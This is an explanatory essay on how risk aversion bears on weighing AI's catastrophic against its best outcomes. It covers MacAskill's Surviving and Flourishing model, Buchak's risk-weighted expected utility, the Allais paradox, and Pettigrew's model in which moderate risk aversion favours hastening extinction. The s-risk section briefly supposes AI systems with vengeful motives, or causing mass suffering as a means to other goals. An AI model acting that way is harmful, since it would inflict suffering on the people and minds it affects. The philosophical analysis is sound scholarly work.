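# Risk aversion and the weighing of AI's worst and best outcomes

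## What is being compared when AI's downside and upside are weighed?

AI may come to outperform people at nearly every kind of mental work, which could leave the world far worse or far better off than it is now. In the worst cases, humans lose control of AI systems, and humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over the future. In the best cases, AI helps to end poverty and disease and eventually to build a civilisation much larger and happier than today's. People who want to influence the outcome have limited time and money, and they can put most of it into making the worst cases less likely or into making the good cases better. Many people feel that avoiding disaster has to come first. The question is whether it should still come first when improving the good cases would do just as much good on average.

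### Scale, expected value and catastrophe

These comparisons usually start from scale, which is how much better the world would be if people solved a problem. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, a guide from a careers-advice organisation, separates scale from neglectedness (how few resources already go towards the problem) and solvability (how much of it extra resources would solve). A problem of enormous scale can still be a poor use of the next year's work if nobody knows how to make progress on it or thousands of people are already trying.

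Nobody knows which future will happen, so the value at stake has to be some kind of average. The usual choice is expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A project with a 10% chance of solving a whole problem then has the same expected value as one certain to solve a tenth of it. 80,000 Hours scores the two alike and calls the method "a good approximation", though it acknowledges that risk aversion could make them unequal. It is much less clear how good the approximation is when the outcomes range from extinction to near-perfection.

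The bad end of that range is called existential catastrophe, an event, such as extinction or permanent loss of control to AI, that destroys nearly all the value the future could have had. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) explains that a definition based on extinction alone would be too narrow. A totalitarian regime with advanced technology could hold power forever and keep most future people in misery without killing off humanity. And human extinction need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view if humans were replaced by successors, even artificial ones, that were as intelligent and as capable of feeling as people are. Greaves favours defining an existential catastrophe roughly as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She writes that "large" could mean 90%, though 50%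 would also be reasonable.

A definition in terms of lost value already takes the good outcomes into account. Extinction would kill everyone alive and also prevent the future that would have followed, and the size of that second loss depends on how good that future would have been. Andreas Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, points out that even someone sure that survival is good needs to know how good it is before deciding how much weight extinction risk deserves against other priorities. The relevant quantity is value given survival, which is how good the future will be, on average, if no existential catastrophe happens. The higher this value is, the more a catastrophe would destroy and the less room there is for improvement.

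Work to avert the downside and work to secure the upside are sometimes hard to tell apart. The philosophers Toby Ord and Owen Cotton-Barratt have suggested the term "existential eucatastrophe" for an event that is as good as an existential catastrophe is bad, and Greaves lists "friendly" advanced AI among the candidates. She then imagines an event that would make the future very good, and without which the future would be much worse but still better than extinction. If the event is neither nearly certain nor nearly impossible, anyone who makes it more likely both reduces existential risk and raises the chance of a eucatastrophe. Success at getting powerful AI to pursue good aims could be such an event. Whether to describe work on it as averting the downside or securing the upside then depends partly on the baseline one has in mind.

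### Surviving and flourishing

The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, puts numbers on the comparison. He gives extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 100%, where "best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. He then uses two quantities. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe this century, and Flourishing (F) is the value given survival. Forethought's *Supplement* (2025), a more formal companion from the research organisation that published the essays, derives their relation from the ordinary formula for expected value:

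Expected value = S × (value given survival) + (1 − S) × (value given catastrophe)

If a catastrophe leaves a future worth roughly nothing, the last term drops out and the expected value of the future is S × F.

In an illustration he says is close to his own views, MacAskill sets the chance of survival (S) at 80% and the value of the future given survival (F) at 10% of the best feasible future. Raising S to 100% would make a future worth 10% more likely by 20 percentage points, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future. Raising F to 100% instead would turn an 80% chance of a future worth 10% into an 80% chance of one worth 100%, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. Raising F from 10% to only 12.5% would do as much good as removing the whole risk of catastrophe.

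The ratio between the two problems is S(1 − F) divided by F(1 − S), which is above 1 whenever S is larger than F. Forethought puts the ratio at 1.9 when S is 65% and F is 50%. When S is 99% and F is 1%, the ratio is 9,801. Forethought's own guess is around 100. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* cites risk estimates of about 4% for extinction from the forecasting site Metaculus, 1% from a survey of superforecasters, and 16% from Ord for all existential risk this century. These estimates would put S well above F if F is anywhere near 10%. Someone who accepts 10% for F but thinks catastrophe is more than 90% likely should conclude that survival is the larger problem.

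Another argument for a higher ratio is that people who prevent a catastrophe have probably done so in a world that was already in a bad state. Forethought imagines two equally likely worlds, a well-run one with 2% risk and Flourishing at 19%, and a badly run one with 38% risk and Flourishing at 1%. The averages are 20% and 10%, as before. But 95% of preventable catastrophes occur in the badly run world, so the expected value of a rescued future is 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average. The correlation between high risk and low Flourishing is an assumption, and Forethought mentions a reason for the opposite correlation. If a given amount of computing power can yield far more capability than people now realise, AI takeover is a greater danger and the best futures are also better.

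The comparison of scale does not by itself settle where to work. Forethought thinks that improving futures in which humanity survives is more neglected than preventing catastrophe but also harder to make progress on, by factors that roughly cancel. The comparison also assumes risk neutrality, the view that a point of expected value counts the same wherever it comes from. Forethought's *Supplement* states the aim as maximising expected value, so 2 points gained by avoiding extinction are interchangeable with 2 points gained by making a decent future better.

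### Two plans with the same expected value

MacAskill's figures give a simple test of that last assumption. On a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 100, there is today a 20% chance of 0 and an 80% chance of 10. Plan A eliminates the risk of extinction and changes nothing else. Plan B leaves that risk at 20% and raises the value of futures in which humanity survives from 10 to 12.5.

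| | Chance of catastrophe (value 0) | Value given survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 20% | 10 | 8 |
| Plan A | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| Plan B | 20% | 12.5 | 10 |

Each plan adds 2 points on average. Plan A turns a 0 into a 10 in one case out of five, and Plan B adds 2.5 points in each of the other four. A risk-neutral judge has no reason to prefer one over the other.

MacAskill measures a future's value by comparing it with gambles. A future is worth 10 if it is exactly as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future with a 90% chance of extinction. Someone who finds that gamble reckless would give the safe future a higher number, so the numbers already reflect any aversion to risk, and applying a theory of risk aversion to them would count it twice. The method also has consequences that many people will resist. In an essay for the same series, MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse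 argue that one should hope for a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful, and they grant that the view behind this is not intuitively obvious. For the two plans to be a fair test, the numbers have to measure the good in a future without already including an attitude to risk, for instance as the total well-being of everyone who will ever live.

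The example also simplifies the good outcomes. A value of 10 given survival could be a sure 10 or an average over futures that differ enormously. *The case for trying to make good futures better* describes a scenario in which humanity, if it survives, has a 10% chance of a near-best future, and every other surviving future is only 1% as good. If the near-best future is worth 100, the average is about 11, which is close to the figure in the table, but there is a 90% chance that the actual value is 1. Expected value doesn't reflect this spread, though it may matter to someone who is risk-averse.

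### Where unequal weighting can enter

Anyone who thinks one plan better than the other has to depart from the plain calculation somewhere. There are four places to do it.

The most obvious thing being compared is the value of outcomes. The step from 0 to 10 may matter more than the step from 10 to 20, much as an extra thousand pounds benefits a poor household more than a rich one. A value function, which assigns each outcome a number for how good it is, can flatten out in this way. It can also have a ceiling, or give suffering more weight than happiness. A person who changes the value function can still multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results.

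Another approach leaves the values alone and changes the weight that probabilities carry. Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), the philosopher Lara Buchak's decision theory, can give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would, so a 20% chance of extinction might count as though it were 30%. Ambiguity aversion, which is extra caution when the probabilities themselves are uncertain, also changes this weighting. It is relevant to AI because there is no record of past AI takeovers from which to estimate the chance of one.

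Both of those concern how good the world turns out to be. A donor might care more about what her own money brings about, and dislike the possibility that it achieves nothing. It would matter to her that in four cases out of five the world would have survived without Plan A, which the table does not show.

Tiny probabilities raise a separate difficulty. A 20% risk is large, but one researcher's effect on it may be one part in a million or less, so the argument for the work relies on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value. The same form of argument leads to Pascal's mugging. In the version given in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible*, a stranger asks for 100 dollars and promises an infinite sum the next day. If there is any chance that the promise is true, the deal has infinite expected value and seems worth taking. People who would keep their 100 dollars may want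 to discount very small probabilities in general. They then have to decide whether to discount small chances of preventing a disaster as well as small chances of a magnificent future.

### Catastrophes worth zero and catastrophes worse than zero

The worst outcome in the two plans is a 0. Extinction would count as a 0, and so would an empty world in which machines without feelings carry on after people have gone. Some possible futures are worse. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, works on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale. Its *S-risks* (2017) describes them as risks of outcomes even worse than extinction. Its *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* describes several ways AI could cause such suffering. An AI system might have vengeful motives or cause suffering as a means to some other goal, and a civilisation spread across many stars might exploit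 huge numbers of digital minds for their labour.

A small chance of such a future can change the calculation considerably. Suppose that one percentage point of the 20% risk were a future as far below extinction as the best feasible future is above it, at −100. Today's expected value would drop from 8 to 7. Plan A would then gain 3 points, with more than a third of the gain coming from that single percentage point. The −100 is only an illustration, and people disagree about how bad the worst futures are compared with how good the best ones are. The Center on Long-Term Risk also thinks the worst s-risks are much less likely than human extinction.

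AI takeover is hard to classify because its value depends on what the AI systems do afterwards. Greaves notes that even AI systems without feelings might go on to create large numbers of beings with good lives, in which case their takeover need not be a catastrophe. Forethought treats takeover as worth about zero for most purposes, but describes a case in which its value is very negative because AI systems spread worthless structures through space and displace alien civilisations that would have put the same resources to good use.

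Setting the value of extinction at zero is also only a convention. The substantive assumption is that the future is worth more if humanity survives than if it goes extinct, and Forethought acknowledges that it takes this for granted. Greaves observes that people who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to conclude that early extinction would be bad.

MacAskill's division of the problem makes the word "downside" especially ambiguous. He counts s-risks under Flourishing, because a future full of suffering is one in which somebody survives and things go terribly. He and Moorhouse say little about such futures. Moorhouse explained in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that they wanted a more focused argument and do not think negative futures should be ignored. Under MacAskill's division, preventing astronomical suffering improves the value of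 the future given survival, which puts it in the same category as Plan B. Greaves's definition of existential catastrophe covers any event about as bad as extinction or worse, so preventing astronomical suffering would count as preventing existential catastrophe.

Much of the disagreement over whether AI's downside deserves extra weight comes from people meaning different things by "downside". Someone who means extinction will want to make survival more likely, while someone who means vast suffering may care more about what kind of future survives. Preventing vast suffering also takes different work from preventing extinction. The Center on Long-Term Risk argues that getting AI systems to do what people intend appears neither sufficient nor necessary to prevent s-risks (risks of vast suffering) from AI.

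## Does caution about bad outcomes favour preventing catastrophe over improving the future?

Plan A, which removes the risk of extinction, and Plan B, which improves surviving futures, both have an expected value of 10. Many people would choose Plan A, because it guarantees a value of 10 while Plan B has a one-in-five chance of yielding nothing. This is risk aversion over outcomes, which means preferring a safer prospect for the world to a riskier one with equal or somewhat higher expected value. Decision theorists have two main ways of expressing it as a formula.

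### A curved value function

In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, the chooser gives each possible outcome a number, called its utility, and prefers the option with the highest expected utility. If utility equals value, the chooser is risk-neutral and treats an even chance of a future worth 100 or nothing as equal to a sure 50. But utility can also rise more and more slowly as outcomes improve. If it is the square root of value, for example, a future worth 100 has a utility of 10 and a future worth 25 has a utility of 5, so the same gamble is only as good as a sure 25. The square root is one of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) curves that economists use in models of whether to gamble on AI.

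The curve could reflect a belief that a trillion extra happy lives add less good to a world that already has many trillions, or a dislike of gambling with lives even if each adds the same amount of good. Wilkinson, in *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, interprets it the second way. He argues that curing one more person of blindness is just as valuable however many others have been cured, so the value stays proportional to the number of people and the curve reflects the chooser's attitude to risk.

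### Risk-weighted expected utility

Some caution seems unrelated to extra goods losing their value. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species exactly as much as the last. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second trip has the higher expected pleasure (50 versus 49), yet Pettigrew thinks it quite rational for her to choose the first. If utility just measures her pleasure, that choice is irrational under expected utility theory.

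Risk-weighted expected utility (REU), Lara Buchak's alternative, does have room for it. Take a gamble with three possible outcomes, ranked from worst to best, with values u₁, u₂ and u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. Then:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + p₃) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

The chooser starts with the value of the worst outcome, since she is sure to get at least that much. She then adds the gain in value from the worst outcome to the middle one and the gain from the middle one to the best, each multiplied by a weight. The weight is r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that far and r is the risk function, which never decreases and has r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary expected value.

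Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, gives the example of a trip to the beach that is worth 2 if the weather is cold, 3 if it is warm and 6 if it is hot. The probabilities are 20%, 40% and 40%, so the trip's expected value is 4. If a probability p is given a weight of r(p) = p², the 80% chance of getting at least 3 has a weight of 0.64, and the 40% chance of getting 6 has a weight of 0.16. The trip is then worth 2 + 0.64 × 1 + 0.16 × 3, or 3.12.

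The function r(p) = p² is convex, so its graph lies below the straight line r(p) = p for probabilities between 0 and 1. It reduces small probabilities by a larger proportion than big ones. An 80% chance gets a weight of 64%, while a 10% chance gets a weight of only 1%. The weight that the better outcomes lose goes to the worse ones, so the cold day at the beach counts for 36% of the total instead of 20%. Squaring a probability gives the chance that two independent tries both succeed, so a person with this risk function values a gamble as if she had to play it twice and keep the worse result.

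### The two plans under risk aversion

Plan A gives a sure 10, which is worth 10 under REU. Plan B gives an 80% chance of 12.5. Under REU that chance has a weight of 0.64, so Plan B is worth 8. With a square-root value function, Plan A scores √10, or 3.16, and Plan B scores 0.8 × √12.5, or 2.83. Scores in the table are comparable within each row but not between rows.

| Rule | Today | Plan A | Plan B | Value given survival at which Plan B matches Plan A |
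|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 8 | 10 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Square-root value function | 2.53 | 3.16 | 2.83 | 15.6 |
| REU with r(p) = p² | 6.4 | 10 | 8 | 15.6 |

Both rules favour Plan A, and by the same margin. If a gamble has only one outcome above zero, its REU score is the square of its square-root score, so the two rules always rank such gambles in the same order.

Plan B would have to add 5.6 points to surviving futures instead of 2.5, more than twice as much. Most real projects make much smaller differences than either plan, and for small changes the factor is exactly two. Raising the chance of survival by 1% of its current level is worth as much as raising the value given survival by 2%, whereas for a risk-neutral person it is worth only as much as a 1% rise in that value.

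This degree of caution therefore makes a difference of a factor of two, and it is quite a lot of caution. Few people would swap an even chance of 100 for a sure 26 if they thought that every point was equally good. Someone with r(p) = p^1.5 would be indifferent between that gamble and a sure 35 or so, an attitude Pettigrew describes as moderate. On this milder function, Plan B matches Plan A once surviving futures reach about 14.

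The direction of the result doesn't depend on the exact formula. Plan B replaces Plan A's sure 10 with a chance of 0 and a chance of 12.5, keeping the average the same. Economists call this a mean-preserving spread, and Buchak defines risk aversion as a dislike of such spreads, so anyone who is risk-averse in this sense will prefer Plan A.

Buchak gets a similar ranking for charitable projects. She imagines a world with a small chance of a terrible event worth −100, a small chance of a wonderful one worth 100, and otherwise a neutral outcome worth 0. "Existential insurance" lowers the chance of the terrible event by one percentage point. An "existential lottery" raises the chance of the wonderful one by the same amount. A third programme, a steady improvement, adds a little over 1 point to the neutral outcome. All three add 1 point of expected value, but a risk-averse person ranks the insurance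 first, the steady improvement second and the lottery last. A risk-seeking person ranks them in the opposite order. Buchak finds it surprising that neither puts the steady improvement first, even though it is the only programme that almost always makes some difference.

### When survival is itself a gamble

Buchak's insurance turns a −100 into a 0, and Plan A turns a 0 into a 10. In both cases, the value of the outcome is certain once catastrophe is avoided. That is hard to believe of a future that could last millions of years, and MacAskill's figure of 10 is only an average.

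Suppose that survival brings a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and a 90% chance of one worth 0, in which people carry on but waste almost everything they could have achieved. The average value of survival is still 10. Plan A makes survival certain, so it gives a 10% chance of 100. Under Plan B, humanity survives in only 80% of cases, but 12.5% of surviving futures are excellent, which also gives a 10% chance of 100. If extinction is worth 0, both plans now give a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 0, so no attitude to risk can favour one over the other. Someone might still prefer Plan A because extinction would kill everyone alive, but that is a reason to value extinction below a wasted future rather than a reason to be more cautious about risk.

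Most people's expectations probably fall between these two cases. In the earlier scenario, there was a 10% chance of a near-best future worth 100, and every other surviving future was worth 1. To match Plan A, Plan B has to make near-best futures likely enough to raise the average from 10.9 to 13.6 for a risk-neutral person, to 16.1 with the square-root value function, or to 15.5 with r(p) = p². Caution still favours Plan A, but Plan B now needs only 1.7 to 1.9 times the risk-neutral improvement, compared with 2.25 times when every surviving future was worth 10.

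The preference can also reverse. Suppose again that survival means a 10% chance of 100 and a 90% chance of 0, but that Plan B improves the worthless futures instead of the excellent ones. If it raises their value from 0 to about 2.8, its expected value is again 10. With the square-root function it now scores 2 against Plan A's 1, and with r(p) = p² it scores 2.4 against 1. When Plan A prevents extinction, the result is usually a worthless future, while Plan B makes most of those worthless futures a little better. Everyone who dislikes mean-preserving spreads will prefer Plan B here.

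So risk aversion is a reason to improve the worst outcomes, and it favours preventing extinction only to the extent that extinction is much worse than what would otherwise happen. It could favour protecting a surviving civilisation from permanent dictatorship as strongly as it favours ensuring that civilisation survives, even though MacAskill's division would count preventing dictatorship as improving the future. It gives little support to work that makes an already good future magnificent.

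### What Greaves and MacAskill's argument supports

The best-known claim that risk aversion supports preventing catastrophe comes from an early draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, in which Greaves and MacAskill defend the view that the best options are usually the ones with the best effects on the very long run. They distinguish two kinds of risk aversion. A donor who wants to be sure that her own money does some good may well prefer buying bed nets against malaria to funding a tiny chance of preventing human extinction. But a donor who is risk-averse about the total welfare in the world should care more about preventing extinction, because welfare would be far lower if it happened, whereas bed nets do most of their good in a world that is going to last, which is already the better outcome. Greaves and MacAskill add that they see strong objections to being risk-averse about total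 welfare at all.

The later version, *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), argues more briefly that the projects it discusses are ways of reducing catastrophic risks, and that risk aversion generally strengthens the case for reducing risks. A note adds that the differences between a curved utility function and REU don't matter for the paper's purposes.

The argument is convincing as a reply to people who expect caution to favour bed nets. It gives much less support for Plan A over Plan B, because it compares preventing catastrophe with helping people now, not with improving the futures of survivors. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* also counts a broad range of outcomes as catastrophes. Its AI scenarios include futures in which an AI system or an authoritarian leader settles the stars with a huge population, and work on these scenarios aims to make those lives go better. Under MacAskill's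 later division, much of this work would count as improving the value of the future given survival.

### Maximin

The most extreme form of risk aversion is maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It favours Plan A over Plan B by 10 to 0, and would do so even if Plan B made every surviving future perfect. But this depends on Plan A removing the risk completely. If Plan A only cut the risk of extinction from 20% to 0.1%, extinction would still be possible under either plan, and maximin would rank them equally. Buchak points out that a follower of maximin might even prefer a programme that makes everyone slightly healthier in every outcome, including nuclear war, to one that makes nuclear war less likely.

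Extinction need not be the worst possible outcome. If there is any chance of astronomical suffering, only the severity of that suffering matters under maximin. Greaves and MacAskill reject maximin but think it would still direct attention to the long run, because the worst outcomes of any option are ones in which most of the future has highly negative value or, at best, very little value. Milder risk aversion raises a related problem, because saving humanity also raises the chance that humanity survives into a terrible future. Pettigrew uses REU to argue that risk-averse people should sometimes prefer to hasten extinction.

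Few people defend maximin as an attitude to risk. The philosopher John Rawls argued for a principle of this kind in designing a just society, but Zhao observes in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that even he didn't base it on extreme risk aversion. On Zhao's reading, Rawls thought that reasonable people would be unwilling to impose sacrifices on others for their own possible gain.

### The Allais preferences and independence

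It is a further question whether moderate caution is reasonable. The most famous evidence that sensible people don't follow expected utility theory is a puzzle from 1953 by the French economist Maurice Allais. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets and the following prizes, in millions of dollars:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Option 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
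| Option 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Option 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people prefer option 1 to option 2 because they don't want to risk a sure million. They also prefer option 4 to option 3, since both are unlikely to win and option 4 has the larger prize. But tickets 12–100 pay the same in options 1 and 2, and the same in options 3 and 4. If one ignores those tickets, the two choices are identical. Pettigrew notes that no way of assigning utilities to the prizes makes both preferences fit expected utility theory.

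These people violate the independence axiom, which Leonard Savage's version of the theory calls the sure-thing principle. Under this axiom, if two options have the same result in some cases, replacing that result with another in both options should not change which option is better. REU can fit the Allais preferences because it doesn't obey the axiom. For example, if the value of money follows a square root and r(p) = p², option 1 beats option 2 by 1 to 0.992, and option 4 beats option 3 by 0.022 to 0.012.

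The pattern that looks sensible in a lottery looks stranger in the choice between the plans. Suppose Plan B raises the value of surviving futures to 14. With r(p) = p² it scores 9, so Plan A is still better. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the future will be worth 100 whatever anybody does, and the plans matter only in the other 10% of cases. Plan B now wins, by 83.1 to 82.9, because all the outcomes the plans affect are among the worst tenth of possibilities, and REU gives nearly the same extra weight to everything in that tenth. So under REU, whether to prevent catastrophe or improve the future depends on how good things will be in cases where the choice makes no difference. A curved value function never has this consequence, because whatever the plans share adds the same amount to both scores.

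Buchak doesn't accept that this makes REU irrational. She thinks there is no uniquely rational way to weigh the chance of doing better against the chance of doing worse, and that a person may care about the overall shape of a gamble. Pettigrew and the philosopher Rachael Briggs argue that only people who maximise expected utility are rational, and Briggs adds that followers of REU lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak replies that neither argument succeeds, though she grants that her theory has some drawbacks.

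Another objection concerns the Allais preferences themselves. Thoma and Weisberg (2019), in *No escape from Allais*, argue that REU applies only to "grand world" outcomes, which include everything the chooser cares about, and that REU has trouble recovering the usual preferences when outcomes are described this way. Winning a million dollars is not a grand-world outcome, because the winner's life could still go well or badly, so even the guaranteed million is a gamble over possible lives. Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, had defended REU against an earlier version of the objection, but Thoma and Weisberg find problems with both of her replies. The same objection applies to Plan A, because its sure 10 is an average over different possible futures.

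### Caution with other people's lives

Snowden (2015) argues in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences...* that risk aversion is unjustified when the chooser's preferences are altruistic, even if it is rational elsewhere. On this view, a person might be entitled to be cautious with her own money but not with a charity's. This seems counterintuitive. Zhao imagines a game-show contestant who has won $50,000 for a charity that buys mosquito nets. She can stop, or she can try a question that she has a 10% chance of answering correctly, for $1 million or nothing. Every dollar would do as much good as the last, so trying has twice the expected value of stopping, but stopping still seems permissible.

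Zhao nevertheless thinks that nearly everyone should maximise expected moral value, and his argument starts from what happens over many decisions. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people. One treatment has an even chance of saving all of them or none, and another is sure to save 400. In a single outbreak, a cautious official might choose the safe treatment. But over 100 such outbreaks with independent results, the risky treatment has only a 2.8% chance of saving no more people in total than the safe one. All but the most risk-averse people would want officials to use the risky treatment every time.

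Zhao applies this to a single decision through resolute choice, the principle that one should choose the best long-term plan and carry it out even when a particular step looks unattractive by itself. A cautious person who judges each decision separately will keep choosing the safe option and end up with a series of choices she likes less than another she could easily have made. Zhao also makes the argument for society as a whole, saying that each person should follow the rule that would give the best prospect if everybody followed it. An official who makes an exception for her own outbreak claims a privilege that she would deny to others in the same position.

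Thoma (2019) uses similar reasoning against REU in *Risk aversion and the long run*. She argues that if people care about how whole courses of action turn out, REU gives approximately the same advice as expected utility theory and is no real alternative to it.

Wilkinson proves that if one option has a higher expected value than another, enough further risky decisions will make REU with any continuous risk function agree with expected value. The same holds for most curved utility functions. But the number of decisions needed can be large. He compares curing one person of blindness for certain with a 1% chance of curing 101. Someone with a square-root utility function prefers the certain cure until the choice comes up more than 2,540 times, and with a logarithmic function it takes about 5,060. Exponential utility functions never agree with expected value, however many times the choice is repeated.

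Wilkinson also finds exceptions that are relevant to AI. The theorems don't apply to options with equal expected value, such as Plans A and B, so a risk-averse person can keep preferring Plan A however many other decisions she faces. And for any number of later decisions, she can still choose the cautious option if the stakes of the current one are high enough. Zhao concedes this too. His argument excludes cases where the stakes of one decision far outweigh those of all the others, and his example is an ordinary person making a choice that affects a million lives. A choice that affects whether humanity survives is a much clearer case.

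Stefánsson, in *Longtermism and social risk-taking*, argues that taking a long view should make society more willing to take risks. A planner who judges a risky policy together with all the risks society will face later should accept some policies that look too dangerous in isolation, and longtermists consider more of those later risks. This may be right for gambles that society can recover from losing, but extinction would prevent the later gambles that were supposed to balance the loss. The argument also needs the gambles to be independent, and the efforts of the many people who work on AI risk are not, because they are all betting on the same event. Zhao himself points out that repetition offers no protection if a single coin toss settles every bet. Value elsewhere in a vast universe might supply some of the independent risks that human decisions will not.

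The long-run argument therefore gives little reason to be risk-neutral about AI catastrophe, even if it works well for disease control. Risk neutrality also faces a separate problem when applied to the whole future. In *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, Wilkinson argues that our evidence supports a probability distribution whose possibilities are so extreme at both ends that the future's expected value is undefined. Someone who relied on expected value alone would then have to say that no real option is better than any other. The averages for Plans A and B assume that this problem doesn't arise.

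None of this shows that caution is morally required. If different attitudes to risk are all rational, somebody has to decide which one should govern a choice that affects everyone. Buchak lists three candidates: the attitudes of the people choosing, the attitudes of the people affected, and some objectively correct attitude. Since most people are risk-averse, she expects many ways of deciding to favour caution, and she has separately defended a principle that makes caution the default when choosing for others.

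Using people's actual attitudes to risk could also have the opposite effect in the cases that matter most here. Buchak notes that many people have an S-shaped risk function, which means they are cautious about likely gains but give small chances of very large gains more weight than their probabilities. Such people buy both insurance and lottery tickets. If their attitudes set the standard, a project with a small chance of bringing about a very good future could deserve more weight than its expected value alone would give it, as could a project to prevent extinction.

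## Can risk aversion count against preserving humanity?

Saving humanity also makes a long future of misery more likely, and a risk-averse person gives that possibility extra weight. Starting from assumptions that longtermists tend to accept, Pettigrew argues that a moderately risk-averse person should give money to hasten human extinction rather than to prevent it.

### Two charities and four futures

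In Pettigrew's model, a donor can give to the Happy Future Fund, which tries to prevent extinction, or to the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. She can also do nothing. The future can go in four ways:

| Future | What happens | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long happy | 10 billion people at a time live extraordinarily good lives for a billion years | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 |
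| Mediocre | Humanity lasts a long time with mixed lives, or less long with better ones | 10¹¹ | about 99% |
| Early extinction | Humanity dies out within a century | 10⁴ | 1 in 100 |
| Long miserable | 10 billion people at a time live in unremitting pain for a billion years | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million |

One unit is a year of extraordinarily happy life. Each future's value is its total pleasure minus its total pain, and the worst pain counts as much as the greatest pleasure. Moral views that give suffering extra weight would make the miserable future even worse, but the argument doesn't depend on them. The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Pettigrew grants this because longtermists often point to the great rise in average human well-being over the past thousand years and expect it to continue.

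The Happy Future Fund lowers the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. The other three futures share that probability in proportion to how likely they already were, so each becomes about 0.001% more likely and the odds of happiness over misery stay at 100 to 1. The Quiet End Foundation has the opposite effect. The Fund is far better by expected value. It adds about a billion units, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 years of life.

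### How moderate caution reverses the ranking

REU gives the happy future, as the best outcome, a weight of r(p). The miserable future gets whatever weight the others leave over, which is 1 − r(1 − q) if its probability is q. With r(p) = p^1.5, the two weights are:

Long happy: (10⁻⁵)^1.5 ≈ 3.2 × 10⁻⁸

Long miserable: 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1.5 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻⁷

Since one future is exactly as good as the other is bad, only their weights matter, and odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the good future have become weights of about 5 to 1 against it. The whole prospect now scores about −1.1 trillion units, far below the 10,000 that certain extinction would score.

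Donations follow the same pattern. When the Happy Future Fund makes both long futures slightly more likely, the score loses about three times as much from the added chance of misery as it gains from the added chance of happiness. The mediocre future offsets a little of the net loss, but a donation to the Fund still lowers the score by about 9 million units, and a donation to the Quiet End Foundation raises it by about as much.

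The reversal comes mostly from indifference to a very unlikely benefit, and less from fear of the worst case. The happy future's weight is about 1/316 of its probability, while the miserable future's weight is only one and a half times its probability.

Pettigrew calls this attitude moderate. Someone who has it values an even chance of 100 or nothing the same as a sure 35 or so. They would also take a sure 72 over an 80% chance of 100, and a sure 4 over a 10% chance of 100, and none of these choices seems extreme.

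But he doesn't recommend extinction. He presents the result as a challenge to longtermists, who usually assume that morality requires people to maximise expected value once they have settled what is valuable. He expects many readers to take the result as proof that something is wrong with the longtermists' ethics. He says he doesn't know what overall conclusion to draw, and hopes to make people think harder about risk without changing where they give.

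### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew tries many changes to the model. Including animals and digital minds makes no difference if it multiplies every value by the same factor, and it increases the Quiet End Foundation's lead if most of these extra beings would exist only in the long futures. The happy future might also be better than he assumes, because art and science could add to its value without their absence making the miserable future worse. With r(p) = p^1.5, the ranking would still hold if the happy future were two and a half times as good as he assumes, and with r(p) = p^1.6, it would hold even if that future were eight times as good.

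Another possible reply is that the existence of intelligent beings is good in itself, even if they suffer. Pettigrew thinks that people value humanity for what it could do, such as creating art and caring for one another, and that it never does these things in the miserable future. He answers appeals to past generations in a similar way. Those generations may have made sacrifices so that humanity would continue, but they presumably wanted it to continue in a form they would have thought good.

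Pettigrew's conclusion also holds for any initial probability of extinction, and under large changes in how much the charities can affect that probability. It depends much more on the probabilities of the two long futures. With r(p) = p^1.5 and everything else in the model unchanged, hastening extinction scores better only if the probability of the miserable future is above about 4 in 100 million. He assumes 10 in 100 million, so someone who thought the miserable future a third as likely as he does would support the Happy Future Fund.

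The table gives the same threshold for other cases, using his values for the four futures. Hastening extinction is better when the probability of misery is above the figure shown.

| Chance of the long happy future | Risk-neutral | r(p) = p^1.5 | r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 24 million | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 32,000 | 1 in 1 million |
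| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 31 | 1 in 100 |

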